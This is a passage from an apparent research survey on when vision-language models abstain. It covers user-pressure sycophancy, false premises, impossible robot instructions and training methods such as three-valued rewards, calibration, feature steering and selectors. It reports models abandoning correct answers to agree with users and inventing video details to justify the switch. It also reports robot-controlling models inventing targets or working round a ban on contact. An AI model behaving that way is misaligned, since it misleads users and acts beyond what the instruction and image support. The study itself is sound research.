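A rule based on insensitivity is more selective but has the same problem. In one analysis of Qwen3-VL on POPE, 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of answers were wrong, compared with none of the most sensitive fifth. Withholding the least sensitive fifth would still discard 8.5 right answers for each error it removed, so it would be worthwhile only if the penalty for an error were more than 8.5 times the credit for a right answer.

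The right policy therefore depends on how often the prior is wrong in a given use. Someone sorting holiday photos can accept the usual answer almost every time, but a person who checks shoes for counterfeit logos expects some to have the wrong number of stripes, so an answer that repeats the usual number is of very little use.

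## Errors from agreeing with the user or the question

Text in a prompt can override the image, just as a prior can. The text favours a wrong answer when a user insists on a wrong count or asks about a car that isn't in the picture. Researchers call several failures of this kind sycophancy, but the failures differ in what the model should have done and in what an abstention rule could detect.

### Three meanings of sycophancy

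Sycophancy under user pressure occurs when a model changes or chooses its answer to agree with the user. If the model correctly counts three chairs in an image and the user insists there are four, the model should keep its answer. Abstaining would avoid the mistake but also give up a correct answer.

A model can accept a false premise in a question even when the user has stated no opinion. "What colour is the car?" presupposes a car, so if the photo shows an empty street, every colour is wrong. The model should reply that it can't see a car. The user may have no view about the car and may have uploaded the wrong photo.

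Hong and Quan use "visual sycophancy" more narrowly. When a user asks for a car's colour but sends a black frame, the model is visually sycophantic if it detects that the frame is blank, its output depends on the frame, and it still names a colour. They found no case of robust refusal, in which a model detects the blank frame and reports this or declines to answer.

| Case | Best response | How to test for the failure |
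|---|---|---|
| Three chairs, user insists on four | "Three" | Ask for the count without the user's claim |
| Empty street, "What colour is the car?" | "I can't see a car" | Ask separately whether there is a car |
| Black frame, "What colour is the car?" | "The image is blank" | Check whether the model registers the blank and whether its output depends on it |

These categories overlap. A model that answers "red" when shown a black frame has also accepted the false premise that there is a car to describe. But unlike user pressure and false premises, which are features of the input, visual sycophancy is a hypothesis about what happens inside the model, so the answer alone doesn't establish it. A model that fails to register the blank frame, or one that takes a language shortcut, could also answer "red".

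The word "sycophancy" also suggests a wish to please, which a model's answer about the black frame can't demonstrate. The kind of training Kalai and colleagues describe, which rewards guessing, would lead a model to name a colour whether or not anyone expected one.

### Why the wrong answer can look confident

The argument that abstention misses errors made under user pressure has four steps:

1. The user's claim is part of the input.
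2. The claim raises the probability of the answer it names.
3. A confidence score computed after the claim depends on the same probabilities or internal states.
4. So a wrong answer that the user suggested can get a high score, and the threshold releases it.

Step 1 is true of any conversation, and most of the evidence concerns step 2. *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used 150 simple four-option questions from each of ten categories, such as colour, counting and the presence of objects. After a correct first answer, the user named a wrong option and asked the model to answer again. The user either suggested the wrong option, hinted that the first answer was wrong, or rejected that answer outright and demanded a change. The table gives the share of cases in which the model abandoned the right answer.

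| Model | Counting, suggestion | Counting, gentle | Counting, demand | All tasks, suggestion | All tasks, gentle | All tasks, demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 34.7% | 58.7% | 81.3% | 30.9% | 30.6% | 56.8% |
| Gemini | 53.3% | 72.0% | 90.7% | 50.3% | 50.1% | 78.9% |
| InternLM-XC2-7B | 46.7% | 38.7% | 55.3% | 41.9% | 29.7% | 47.9% |
| InternVL-1.5-26B | 93.3% | 89.3% | 76.7% | 95.8% | 89.6% | 86.5% |
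| LLaVA-1.5 | 99.3% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 99.4% | 94.6% | 89.7% |

A firmer tone made GPT-4V and Gemini give in to the user's objections more often, but made LLaVA-1.5 give in less often. In the two model families that Li and colleagues tested at different sizes, the larger model gave in more often in five of six comparisons. Repeating the wrong claim for up to five rounds added little, so most of the effect came from the first objection.

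These rates probably overstate how far the models came to treat the user's answer as correct. The user asked for a particular option rather than only expressing an opinion, and a model trained to follow instructions may choose that option simply because it was told to.

These models are old, but newer ones still have the problem. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) asked video models to agree or disagree with false claims made in an expert's voice, for example by a user who said they had "carefully studied this video". People were right on 89.6% of one set of claims and 94.5% of another, well above every model. Pi, Miao and colleagues, in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, found that multimodal models are much more sycophantic about images than about text.

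Step 4 doesn't follow automatically. For the open models, Li and colleagues counted the option with the highest raw score as the model's answer. With four options, that option could have a probability only just above 25%. Their results therefore show that the wrong answer often scores highest, but not by how much.

The log-odds calculation used for the banana shows when the lead becomes large. Suppose the model is choosing between "three" and "four" as the number of chairs. The image adds 2 to the log-odds of "three", which alone gives it a probability of 0.88. The user's claim subtracts u.

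| Weight of the claim, u | Log-odds of "three" | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | three | 0.88 |
| 1 | +1 | three | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | tie | 0.50 |
| 3 | −1 | four | 0.73 |
| 4 | −2 | four | 0.88 |
| 5 | −3 | four | 0.95 |

With a penalty of 3 and a threshold of 0.75, the system abstains as intended when u is 1, 2 or 3, because moderate pressure makes the model unsure. At u = 4, the model is as confident in the wrong answer as it was in the right one before the user spoke, so the system gives the wrong answer.

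The argument therefore applies when the user's claim outweighs the image by a wide margin. This is probably common in LLaVA-1.5, because a claim that overturns 99% of its answers must outweigh even strong image evidence. GPT-4V abandoned about 31% of its answers after a mere suggestion, so more of its errors may be cases where the claim only narrowly outweighed the image.

Other scores have the same weakness if the system computes them after the user's claim. Repeated samples will agree on "four" if the user's objection is in every prompt. A model that has just agreed with the user may also report high confidence, or judge its answer correct when asked to check it.

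A trained selector might do better. Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict from LLaVA-1.5's internal states whether the model would give in to pressure. The probe's AUROC was about 0.65 in the middle layers, and reached about 0.75 in the last layers of versions they had trained to resist pressure. So the internal states help predict when the model will give in, but not accurately enough for a strict threshold.

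### Comparing answers with and without the claim

To detect the effect of the user's claim, the system could run the VLM once on the image with a neutral question and again on the whole conversation, then abstain if the answer changes or its log-odds shift by more than a set amount. At u = 4, both runs have a confidence of 0.88, but the log-odds move from +2 to −2, so the system can detect an error that it would miss from either confidence score alone. The Visual Sensitivity Index makes a similar comparison by blurring part of the image.

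The neutral run must leave out every turn that contains the claim, including any reply in which the model has already agreed.

The shift measures how much the user influenced the answer, not whether the user was right, so a good correction also produces a shift. LLaVA-1.5 initially answered 84.7% of Li and colleagues' questions correctly. Averaged over the three tones, it changed 94.6% of its right answers when the user proposed a wrong one, and accepted 98.6% of corrections when its first answer was wrong.

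If these rates hold over 1,000 questions, and careful users object to 5% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, the model changes about 40 right answers to wrong ones and 121 wrong answers to right ones. A rule that withholds every changed answer removes 40 errors and 121 right answers, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is more than three times the credit for a right answer. If careless users instead object to 30% of all answers, the rule removes about 240 errors and 45 right answers, which is worthwhile at almost any penalty.

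The system could return to its first answer instead of abstaining. With the careless users, this would restore about 240 right answers but lose 45 corrections. With the careful users, it would lose more right answers than it restored.

A better rule would weight the user's claim by the user's reliability. Suppose the user and the model make independent errors, and the user reports the true count with probability r. The correct weight is then u = ln(r/(1 − r)). For a user who is right 80% of the time, u is 1.39, which leaves "three" with log-odds of 0.61 and a probability of 0.65. At a penalty of 3, the system should abstain, even though the model's first answer was right. A weight of 4 would suit only a user who is right about 98% of the time. By this rule, sycophancy means giving the user more weight than their reliability justifies. Li and colleagues' sycophancy rates can't measure that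 excess directly, because the user in those tests is always wrong.

No published experiment appears to have tested such a shift as a trigger for abstention in VLMs. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) comes closest. It compares a model's reported readings of the image with and without pressure, but does so to study sycophancy in the model's written reasoning, which can occur without a sycophantic final answer and vice versa. A test of the abstention rule would need to include users who are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and report how many valid corrections the rule blocks.

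The comparison is harder when the question has a false premise. Removing the user's opinion from the chair conversation leaves the question intact, but "What colour is the car?" can't be asked without mentioning the car. The system would first have to check whether the picture contains one. This could work, because the models in the spatial tests by Zhang and colleagues could often tell when an object was hidden.

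### When "are you sure?" makes abstention worse

One simple confidence check is to ask the model "are you sure?" and abstain if it withdraws its answer. This works only if models withdraw wrong answers more readily than right ones, and sycophancy removes that difference.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues found in *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* that video models withdraw correct answers when a user says they are wrong, and often invent details about the video to justify the change. A plausible explanation can make the withdrawal look like careful reconsideration, so asking the model for its reasons may not expose the problem.

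Li and colleagues' rates roughly indicate how well a withdrawn answer would signal an error. For a yes-or-no signal like this, the AUROC is ½(1 + d), where d is the share of wrong answers the model withdraws minus the share of right answers it withdraws.

| Model | Gave up right answers | Gave up wrong answers | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 94.6% | 98.6% | 0.52 |
| InstructBLIP | 68.8% | 71.4% | 0.51 |
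| BLIP-2 | 38.3% | 25.6% | 0.44 |

When users proposed a specific alternative answer, BLIP-2 changed its right answers more often than its wrong ones. A neutral "are you sure?" might give different results.

For LLaVA-1.5, an answer that survives the challenge is more trustworthy. Out of 1,000 answers, about 46 right ones and 2 wrong ones would survive, so keeping only those would reduce selective risk from 15.3% to 4.5%. But most of the withdrawals would be over-abstention, because the rule would withhold about 801 right answers. At a penalty of 3, the total score would fall from 388 to about 39.

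### Instructions that cannot be carried out

When a VLM controls a robot, accepting a false premise leads to an action instead of a wrong sentence. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 6,069 instructions based on 1,250 images from robotics datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the objects in each image and their states, fixed rules identified what a robot could not do, and templates turned the results into instructions.

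Some instructions referred to objects that weren't there, such as a rubber duck. Others were ambiguous, contradictory or physically impossible. Still others required a sense the robot lacked, such as smell, or asked it to turn off a monitor that was already off. The model was supposed to decline or ask for clarification.

Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, in 39.0% of cases, and Qwen 3.5 27B least often, in 9.2%. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model built for robots, abstained in only 16.5%. Averaged over six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the object was missing but only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. A missing object contradicts the instruction, whereas a model with several candidates can pick one and continue.

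Yeke and colleagues then used a language model to sort GPT-5.4's failures by what the model did instead of abstaining. These were the ten largest groups:

| What GPT-5.4 did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Picked one of several possible targets | 964 |
| Treated an uncertain object as visually confirmed | 702 |
| Invented a target | 430 |
| Planned to search for the object and then act | 287 |
| Replaced a missing sense with a physical test, such as squeezing | 188 |
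| Turned contradictory demands into an ordinary plan | 180 |
| Used another object to get round a ban on contact | 137 |
| Assumed an object's state without checking | 134 |
| Assumed that the task was feasible | 124 |
| Treated a personal preference as a visible property | 110 |

The three largest groups make up nearly two thirds of these cases, and in all three the model chose a target that the instruction and image did not establish. Some of the other plans may be reasonable. A robot that can move should perhaps look for a missing object before giving up, but the benchmark uses single images and counts this as a failure.

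The model abstained less often when it was allowed more reasoning. Yeke and colleagues suggest that the extra steps help the model construct a workaround, which would fit the squeezing and contact cases. They name GPT-5.4 Mini as the model for this test in their set-up but GPT-5.4 in their results, so it is unclear which model the finding describes. Model size made little difference within the GPT-5.4 family.

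Telling the model explicitly that it could abstain had a far larger effect. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, abstention rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a model that refused every instruction would score 100%. The test therefore can't show how many feasible instructions the new prompt would make the model refuse.

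A model may also correct a false premise once, then stop correcting it when the user repeats it. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) tests this in ten-turn conversations about one object in an image. The first three questions describe the object correctly, and the other seven repeat the same false description. The benchmark distinguishes replies that correct the description from replies that answer the main question and ignore the error. Scoring only the first false question would miss a model that stops correcting the description later in the conversation.

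### Text that contradicts the image

Misleading text can also come from the documents that some systems retrieve to help answer questions about an image. A wrong passage enters the input just as a user's claim does. Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 20 models on 2,775 samples with conflicting or insufficient evidence. They kept only questions that required retrieval, and used four scenarios to separate what a model had memorised from how it handled the retrieved material. When that material was noisy or misleading, the models usually failed to deflect (decline with a reply such as "Sorry, I cannot answer").

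The model should decline only when the conflict leaves the answer unclear. If the answer is clear from the image, the model should ignore the passage and answer, just as it should keep its count of three chairs.

*EgoArgus* (2026) measured a similar conflict between video and dialogue. Average accuracy was 63.0% when the two together supported the answer and 18.5% when the dialogue contradicted the video. With contradictory dialogue, Molmo2-8B scored at chance (24.9%) and all the other models scored below chance. Random guessing would have kept their accuracy near chance, so the models must often have chosen the answer that the dialogue suggested. When the dialogue contained the answer and the video was irrelevant, average accuracy was 71.0%.

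A model can also fail to challenge a partner's mistakes in a joint task. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a language model answers questions about an image by questioning a VLM. In one example, the VLM said that a woman's jeans were over her boots, and then that the boots were over the jeans. Two language models noticed a contradiction like this but trusted the latest or most confident report. A human who kept asking from different angles found the right answer, that the boots and jeans were next to each other. This is only one example, but the paper reports the same difference in its wider analysis, where people switched to new lines of questioning while models asked for confirmation.

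Sometimes a model fails to detect a disagreement. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) gave VLMs dialogues between two people who had different private information, and asked whether both understood an expression in the same way. If the two people could have meant the same thing, some models, most clearly Qwen3-VL-8B, treated that as evidence that they did. Assuming agreement leaves a model with little basis for asking a question or abstaining.

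### Doubt that the answer leaves out

A question can also lead a model to answer by presupposing that an answer exists. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested this with 1,404 pairs of simulated physics problems. One version in each pair shows everything needed to answer, while in the other a wall hides the outcome, the video stops before an unpredictable process has finished, or the question has no answer.

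The main score takes the abstention rate on unanswerable questions, subtracts the rate on answerable ones, and multiplies the result by the accuracy on answerable questions. Negative differences count as zero. A model that always abstains or never abstains therefore scores zero. With a standard prompt, the best of 16 VLMs scored 0.292. A guided prompt, which told the models to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, raised the best score to 0.568.

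| Model | Right, answerable (standard → guided) | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% → 72% | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% → 65% | 49% → 78% | 1.5% → 4.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% → 71% | 18% → 64% | 0.7% → 1.7% |
| Qwen3-VL Think | 66% → 65% | 29% → 74% | 1.4% → 5.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47% → 46% | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% |

On 100 questions of each kind, the guided prompt would cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers from about 97 to 41 without losing any right ones. The benchmark includes answerable questions, so we can tell that this improvement isn't just general caution. Gemma's result is less clear because the model also abstained on a quarter of the answerable questions.

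The models were better at spotting a faulty question than missing visual evidence. For the unpredictable processes, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 54.6% of the faulty questions but on only 6.5% of the videos that ended too early. For GPT-5 Pro, the figures were 23.8% and 0.4%. The text alone revealed the fault in these faulty questions. When a wall hid the outcome, the gap was much smaller, because the matching faulty questions asked for details that the video could not show. Whether "What colour is the car?" is faulty also depends on the picture, so good results on obviously faulty questions may not carry over to it.

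Pramono and colleagues trained probes to tell answerable from unanswerable problems using the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B. They trained each probe on one kind of problem and tested it on another, because a probe could easily detect a wall or a shortened video without detecting that evidence was missing. The AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. The highest value came from a probe trained on hidden outcomes and tested on faulty questions about fully visible videos, where it couldn't have relied on the wall. These values are somewhat optimistic, because each is the best result from 37 layers. Restricting the test to problems on which the model had wrongly given an answer changed the results only slightly.

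To test whether this information also affects the output, they computed the average difference between the model's states on unanswerable and answerable problems, and added it to the states at one layer while the model wrote its reply. With the guided prompt, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention on answerable problems from 11% to 54%. Subtracting the difference lowered abstention on unanswerable problems from 67% to 32%. Equally large changes based on the unpredictable processes had much less effect on other kinds of problem, so simply disturbing the model doesn't explain the result.

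With the standard prompt, however, the same addition raised Qwen's abstention on answerable problems only from 0% to 1%. Pramono and colleagues conclude that the prompt controls whether the internal signal affects the answer. This effect was weaker in Gemma and absent in LLaVA-Video, so it isn't a general property of VLMs.

Having a model reason in writing doesn't reliably make it express its doubt in the final answer. In 17–24% of the reasoning texts examined, the models expressed doubt that the final answer left out. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained more often with reasoning than without it, by 4 to 13 percentage points. Qwen3-VL abstained less often with reasoning, and on faulty questions about unpredictable processes its abstention rate fell from 82.3% to 71.7%.

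A rule outside the model could use the model's internal signal for missing evidence to withhold the answer, even if the model never expresses doubt. This would help with the black frame and perhaps the missing car. It would help less with the three chairs, where no evidence is missing.

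## Training a model to abstain

Telling a model that it may abstain can make it do so far more often, but the model then often declines answerable questions too. Training might make the choice more selective, and Madhusudhan and colleagues call for it on the strength of their MM-AQA results. The main methods change different parts of the system:

| Method | What it changes | What makes the decision |
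|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples | The model's weights, through imitation | The model |
| Three-valued reward | The model's weights, through scored attempts | The model |
| Trained confidence | The model's weights, so that it states better confidence figures | A threshold on the stated figure |
| Feature steering | The model's internal states as it reads the prompt | The model |
| Separate selector | Nothing in the model | A threshold on the selector's score |

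### Refusal examples

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. A developer can teach the model to refuse by including questions whose desired output is "I don't know". To also include questions the model is likely to get wrong, the developer must first test it.

R-Tuning, a method for text-only models, trains a model to abstain by asking it its training questions and relabelling the ones it gets wrong. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) drew 256 answers to each question for their text-only version and relabelled a question only if none of the answers was right. These labels reflect what the model could answer when it was tested, so they become outdated as training changes what it can answer.

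### A three-valued reward

Reinforcement learning lets the model respond in its own way and then scores the response. Suppose a right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r. If the answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. Answering therefore pays only if 2p − 1 > r, or

p > (1 + r)/2.

This is Chow's rule in another form. Subtracting r from all three rewards and dividing by 1 − r gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty of c = (1 + r)/(1 − r) for a wrong one. A reward of r = 0 corresponds to a penalty of 1, and r = 0.5 to a penalty of 3.

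In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small text-only models at several values of r. The questions came from medical exams, and each had four options plus "I don't know". Each cell in the last two columns gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining, r | Answering pays if p exceeds | Granite-3.3-2B (text-only) | Qwen3-4B (text-only) |
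|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

At r = −0.5, a random guess among four options earns as much as an abstention, and neither model abstained. Raising r to 0.3 reduced Qwen's right answers by 12.6 percentage points and its wrong answers by 29. Abstaining on a random 41% of questions would have reduced right answers by about 25 points and wrong answers by only 16, so Qwen learned to abstain more often on questions it would have gotten wrong.

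When trained at r = 0.3, Granite abstained on every question, which earns 30 points per hundred questions. Under the same reward, the version trained at r = 0 would have earned 15 − 6 + 0.3 × 78 = 32.4. The test set had only about 100 questions, so this difference is within the noise, but the increase in abstention from 7% to 78% is too large to be noise.

Most of these training studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO can reinforce abstention only if the sampled responses include one. On open-ended maths problems, again text-only, Granite wrote "I don't know" in 0.03% of cases before this training and never after it. Its error rate still fell from 54% to 34%, because it solved more of the problems.

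Jha and colleagues tried to get round this by first fine-tuning Granite on data in which "I don't know" replaced the answer to a random 30% of the medical questions. After reinforcement learning at r = −0.25, this text-only model abstained on 21% of the medical test questions, compared with 7% without the extra step. But it had not learned when to abstain, as 51% of the answers it still gave were wrong, compared with 50% without the extra step.

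In other text-only work, Pan and colleagues vary the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question. If the model answers a question correctly in a share p of its attempts, abstaining earns 1 − 2p, which is +0.67 for one right answer in six attempts and −0.67 for five in six. The threshold for answering stays at p = 0.5, because 2p − 1 > 1 − 2p when p > 0.5, but the difference in expected reward between answering and abstaining doubles. The method beat the fixed reward at abstention on 17 of 31 datasets, but each method was trained only once, so the advantage may be due to chance.

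A reward can also treat unanswerable questions differently from hard ones. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a text-only model with the following scheme:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", and correctly says what is missing | −1 | 1 |

Suppose a model assigns probability q to a question being unanswerable, and would answer correctly half the time if it is answerable. If the model can identify what is missing, refusing has an expected reward of q − (1 − q) and answering has an expected reward of 0.5(1 − q), so refusing is better when q > 0.6. If it can't, refusing is better only when q > 0.83. The scheme discourages needless refusals, but when the model is certain that a question is answerable, guessing always has a higher expected reward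 than refusing, however likely the guess is to be wrong.

### VL-Calibration

The model can instead learn to report how sure it is, and a threshold can then decide whether to abstain. A squared penalty makes honest reports pay. If the model states a confidence s and its answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when s = p.

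Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, split this confidence in two, because a VLM can misread the image or reason badly about an image it has read correctly. Their method works as follows:

1. The model describes the image and states a visual confidence.
2. It reasons about the question, states a reasoning confidence and gives its answer.
3. The harmonic mean of the two figures becomes the overall confidence. This stays close to the lower one, so 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.33, while their ordinary average is 0.55.
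4. Training rewards right answers and applies the squared penalty to the overall confidence.
5. A second squared penalty pulls the visual confidence towards an estimate of how well the image supports the description.

The descriptions aren't labelled as right or wrong, so the estimate in step 5 comes from the model's own probabilities. The method hides a random 80% of the image and measures how much the next-token probabilities change, using the same divergence as the Visual Sensitivity Index. It compares this change with the entropy of the probabilities, which is low when one continuation is much more likely than the others. The estimate is high when the probabilities depend on the image and have low entropy.

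This could help with language shortcuts. In the log-odds example with an image weight of 0.2, the divergence divided by the entropy is 0.11 for the blue banana that the model calls yellow, 0.16 for the yellow banana and 0.28 for the T-shirt. The wrong answer ranks last, whereas token probability ranked it above the right answer about the T-shirt. The separation is less clean on real descriptions. When Gemini 3 Pro judged 1,500 of them, the estimate's AUROC for telling right from wrong was 0.75.

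Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 visual reasoning questions and tested on 13 benchmarks, most of them in mathematics. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Model and training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, best earlier method | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
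| Qwen3-VL-4B, VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 61.0% | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, best earlier method | 73.1% | 0.670 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.764 | 0.071 |

The improvement in AUROC matters most for abstention, because calibration can improve without changing how the models rank their answers by confidence. But the trained models still rank a wrong answer above a right one in almost a quarter of pairs.

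Asking for two confidence figures doesn't help by itself. When Xiao and colleagues split the confidence but left out the visual penalty, the 4B model's AUROC was 0.682, slightly below the 0.694 of the best earlier method, which used one figure. Adding the visual penalty raised it to 0.751, and penalising poorly supported words in the description more heavily raised it to 0.763.

When the images were removed from one set of maths problems, the 4B model's average confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.70 without VL-Calibration training and from 0.83 to 0.22 with it. A drop that large could be used to set a threshold for abstaining. But a missing image is about the most obvious way for visual information to be lacking, and none of the 13 benchmarks contrasts familiar objects with altered versions of them.

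### Dr. No

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, leave the weights alone and push the model's internal states towards abstention. They find the direction of the push with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an internal state down into a small number of active features. Each feature has a strength and a fixed direction in the space of internal states. For LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, an older open VLM, the procedure is:

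1. Write multiple-choice questions about photographs, each with "Unanswerable" as an option. Make some of them unanswerable by swapping the photo, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise or removing the right option.
2. Run the unmodified model, and keep only the unanswerable questions on which it abstained and the answerable ones it got right.
3. Rank the features by how well their strength separates these two groups, and take the top three for abstaining and the top three for answering.
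4. For a new question, add the abstaining directions to the internal state at a chosen layer and subtract the answering ones.
5. Multiply the change by a gate between 0 and 1, which opens further when the abstaining features are already active.

The gate limits over-abstention, but it also stays nearly closed when a question activates none of the abstaining features. The model then answers as before, so the method cannot fix errors on those questions.

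On UNK-VQA, a set of altered image questions, steering raised correct abstention from 33.2% to 50.3% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 37.5% to 31.5%. Steering along ordinary directions, without the autoencoder, raised correct abstention to 45.2% and lowered accuracy to 33.1%. The two methods gained similar amounts of correct abstention for each point of accuracy lost (2.9 and 2.7 points), so the sparse features added little here.

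MM-UPD pairs solvable multiple-choice questions with unsolvable versions. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model answered the solvable question correctly and abstained on the unsolvable one. The "best threshold" row shows the highest result from any of six confidence scores for each kind of question.

| Method | Right option missing | Options don't fit the question | Image doesn't fit the question |
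|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.6 | 37.2 | 53.4 |
| Best threshold | 41.3 | 49.4 | 54.9 |
| Prompt to abstain | 37.7 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| Dr. No | 30.2 | 45.5 | 57.6 |
| Dr. No and prompt | 39.5 | 55.5 | 52.5 |

Without the prompt, Dr. No ranks first only when the image doesn't fit the question. In that case, it raised abstention on the unsolvable versions from 78.1% to 84.6% and lowered accuracy on the solvable ones by 1.2 points. It does worst when the right option is missing. Hasanov and colleagues suggest this is because the question still makes sense and has an answer, so the model has to check the options, which a confidence threshold does better.

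Adding the prompt gave the best result when the options didn't fit, but on UNK-VQA the combination had only 4.0% accuracy on answerable questions. Dr. No slightly outperformed the thresholds in a text-only test on maths problems with Qwen3.5-2B, but did worse than the unmodified model on text-only questions that require several pieces of evidence.

### CLIP-UP and ReFrain

A developer may want to add abstention to a model that already performs well. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) therefore counts how many correct answers the model loses under each method. The starting model was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fine-tuned on 677 answerable questions. Every question included the option "none of the above", which was correct only for unanswerable questions.

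One of the methods under test, CLIP-UP, gives the VLM an extra signal from a CLIP model about how well the image matches the question and each option. Its EmbLoRA version also trains a small set of added weights inside the VLM. Zhang's own method, ReFrain, is a selector on a frozen model:

1. A linear probe reads the scores that the model gives every possible first token of its answer, and estimates whether the question is answerable.
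2. On 2,406 answerable questions set aside for calibration, ReFrain picks the highest threshold that withholds no more than an agreed number of right answers. A budget of 0.5% allows 12.
3. If a new question scores below the threshold, "none of the above" replaces the model's answer. Otherwise the answer stands.

With a budget of zero, the threshold lies at or below the lowest score of any right answer in the calibration set. The calibration questions come from 183 groups of images. If a new group resembles them, the chance that it contains a right answer scoring lower than every right answer in the other 183 is at most 1 in 184, so the chance of losing any right answer in that group is at most 0.54%.

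The test had 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable questions:

| Method | Correct abstention | Right answers lost | Errors corrected | Accuracy, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.63% | – | – | 87.22% |
| ReFrain, zero budget | 61.94% | 0 | 0 | 87.22% |
| ReFrain, 0.5% budget | 74.05% | 8 | 0 | 87.08% |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 64.65% | 62 | 41 | 86.85% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 87.47% | 140 | 33 | 85.32% |
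| ReFrain's probe, default threshold | 92.16% | 298 | 0 | 81.92% |

EmbLoRA's accuracy looks almost unchanged because it corrected 41 wrong answers, which offset most of the 62 correct answers it lost. ReFrain at the 0.5% budget abstained correctly more often than EmbLoRA and lost far fewer correct answers. EmbLoRA did better when the image didn't fit the question (76.8% against 68.4%), where its extra signal should help most.

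Ordinary refusal training abstained correctly more often than ReFrain at either budget, and its cost depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. Compared with ReFrain at the 0.5% budget, these rates imply the following changes per 10,000 questions:

| Share of questions that are unanswerable | Extra correct abstentions | Extra right answers lost | Extra errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
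| 50% | 671 | 117 | 29 |
| 5% | 67 | 223 | 56 |

Zhang then froze the models and thresholds and tested them on 912 answerable and 816 unanswerable questions about science diagrams not used in development. ReFrain at the 0.5% budget raised correct abstention from 21.7% to 66.1% and lost no right answers. EmbLoRA reached 33.3%, losing 7 right answers and correcting 13 wrong ones. Refusal training reached the highest rate, 71.0%, and lost only 4 right answers while correcting 5 wrong ones.

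ReFrain's advantage in keeping right answers therefore varies with the data. The fine-tuned comparison also uses only one small model and one training run. Zhang mentions that part of the gain shrinks when the prompt is reworded.

### Better decisions or better answers?

A model trained to abstain may give fewer wrong answers simply because the training also taught it to answer better. In a text-only study separate from the spatial one, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, divide the change in risk into these two parts. Let r₀ be the error rate before any abstention and c the coverage afterwards. Let A be the number of errors corrected minus the number of right answers spoiled, divided by the number of questions answered. Let D be the share of withheld answers that were originally wrong. Then

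selective risk = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c.

Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. A selector withholds 300 answers, 240 of them wrong, so 160 of the remaining 700 are wrong and the risk is 22.9%. A trained model that withholds equally well (D = 0.8) but also corrects a net 35 errors has A = 0.05 and a risk of 17.9%, and the whole 5-point reduction comes from better answers.

The text-only study found much the same pattern. It compared TruthRL, which uses the three-valued reward with r = 0, against selectors on the untrained model, across three models and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of the answers TruthRL withheld had originally been wrong. For the selectors, the figure was 59.5% with a simple token-probability score and 84.6% with a score based on agreement in meaning between samples. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with A averaging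 5.1%.

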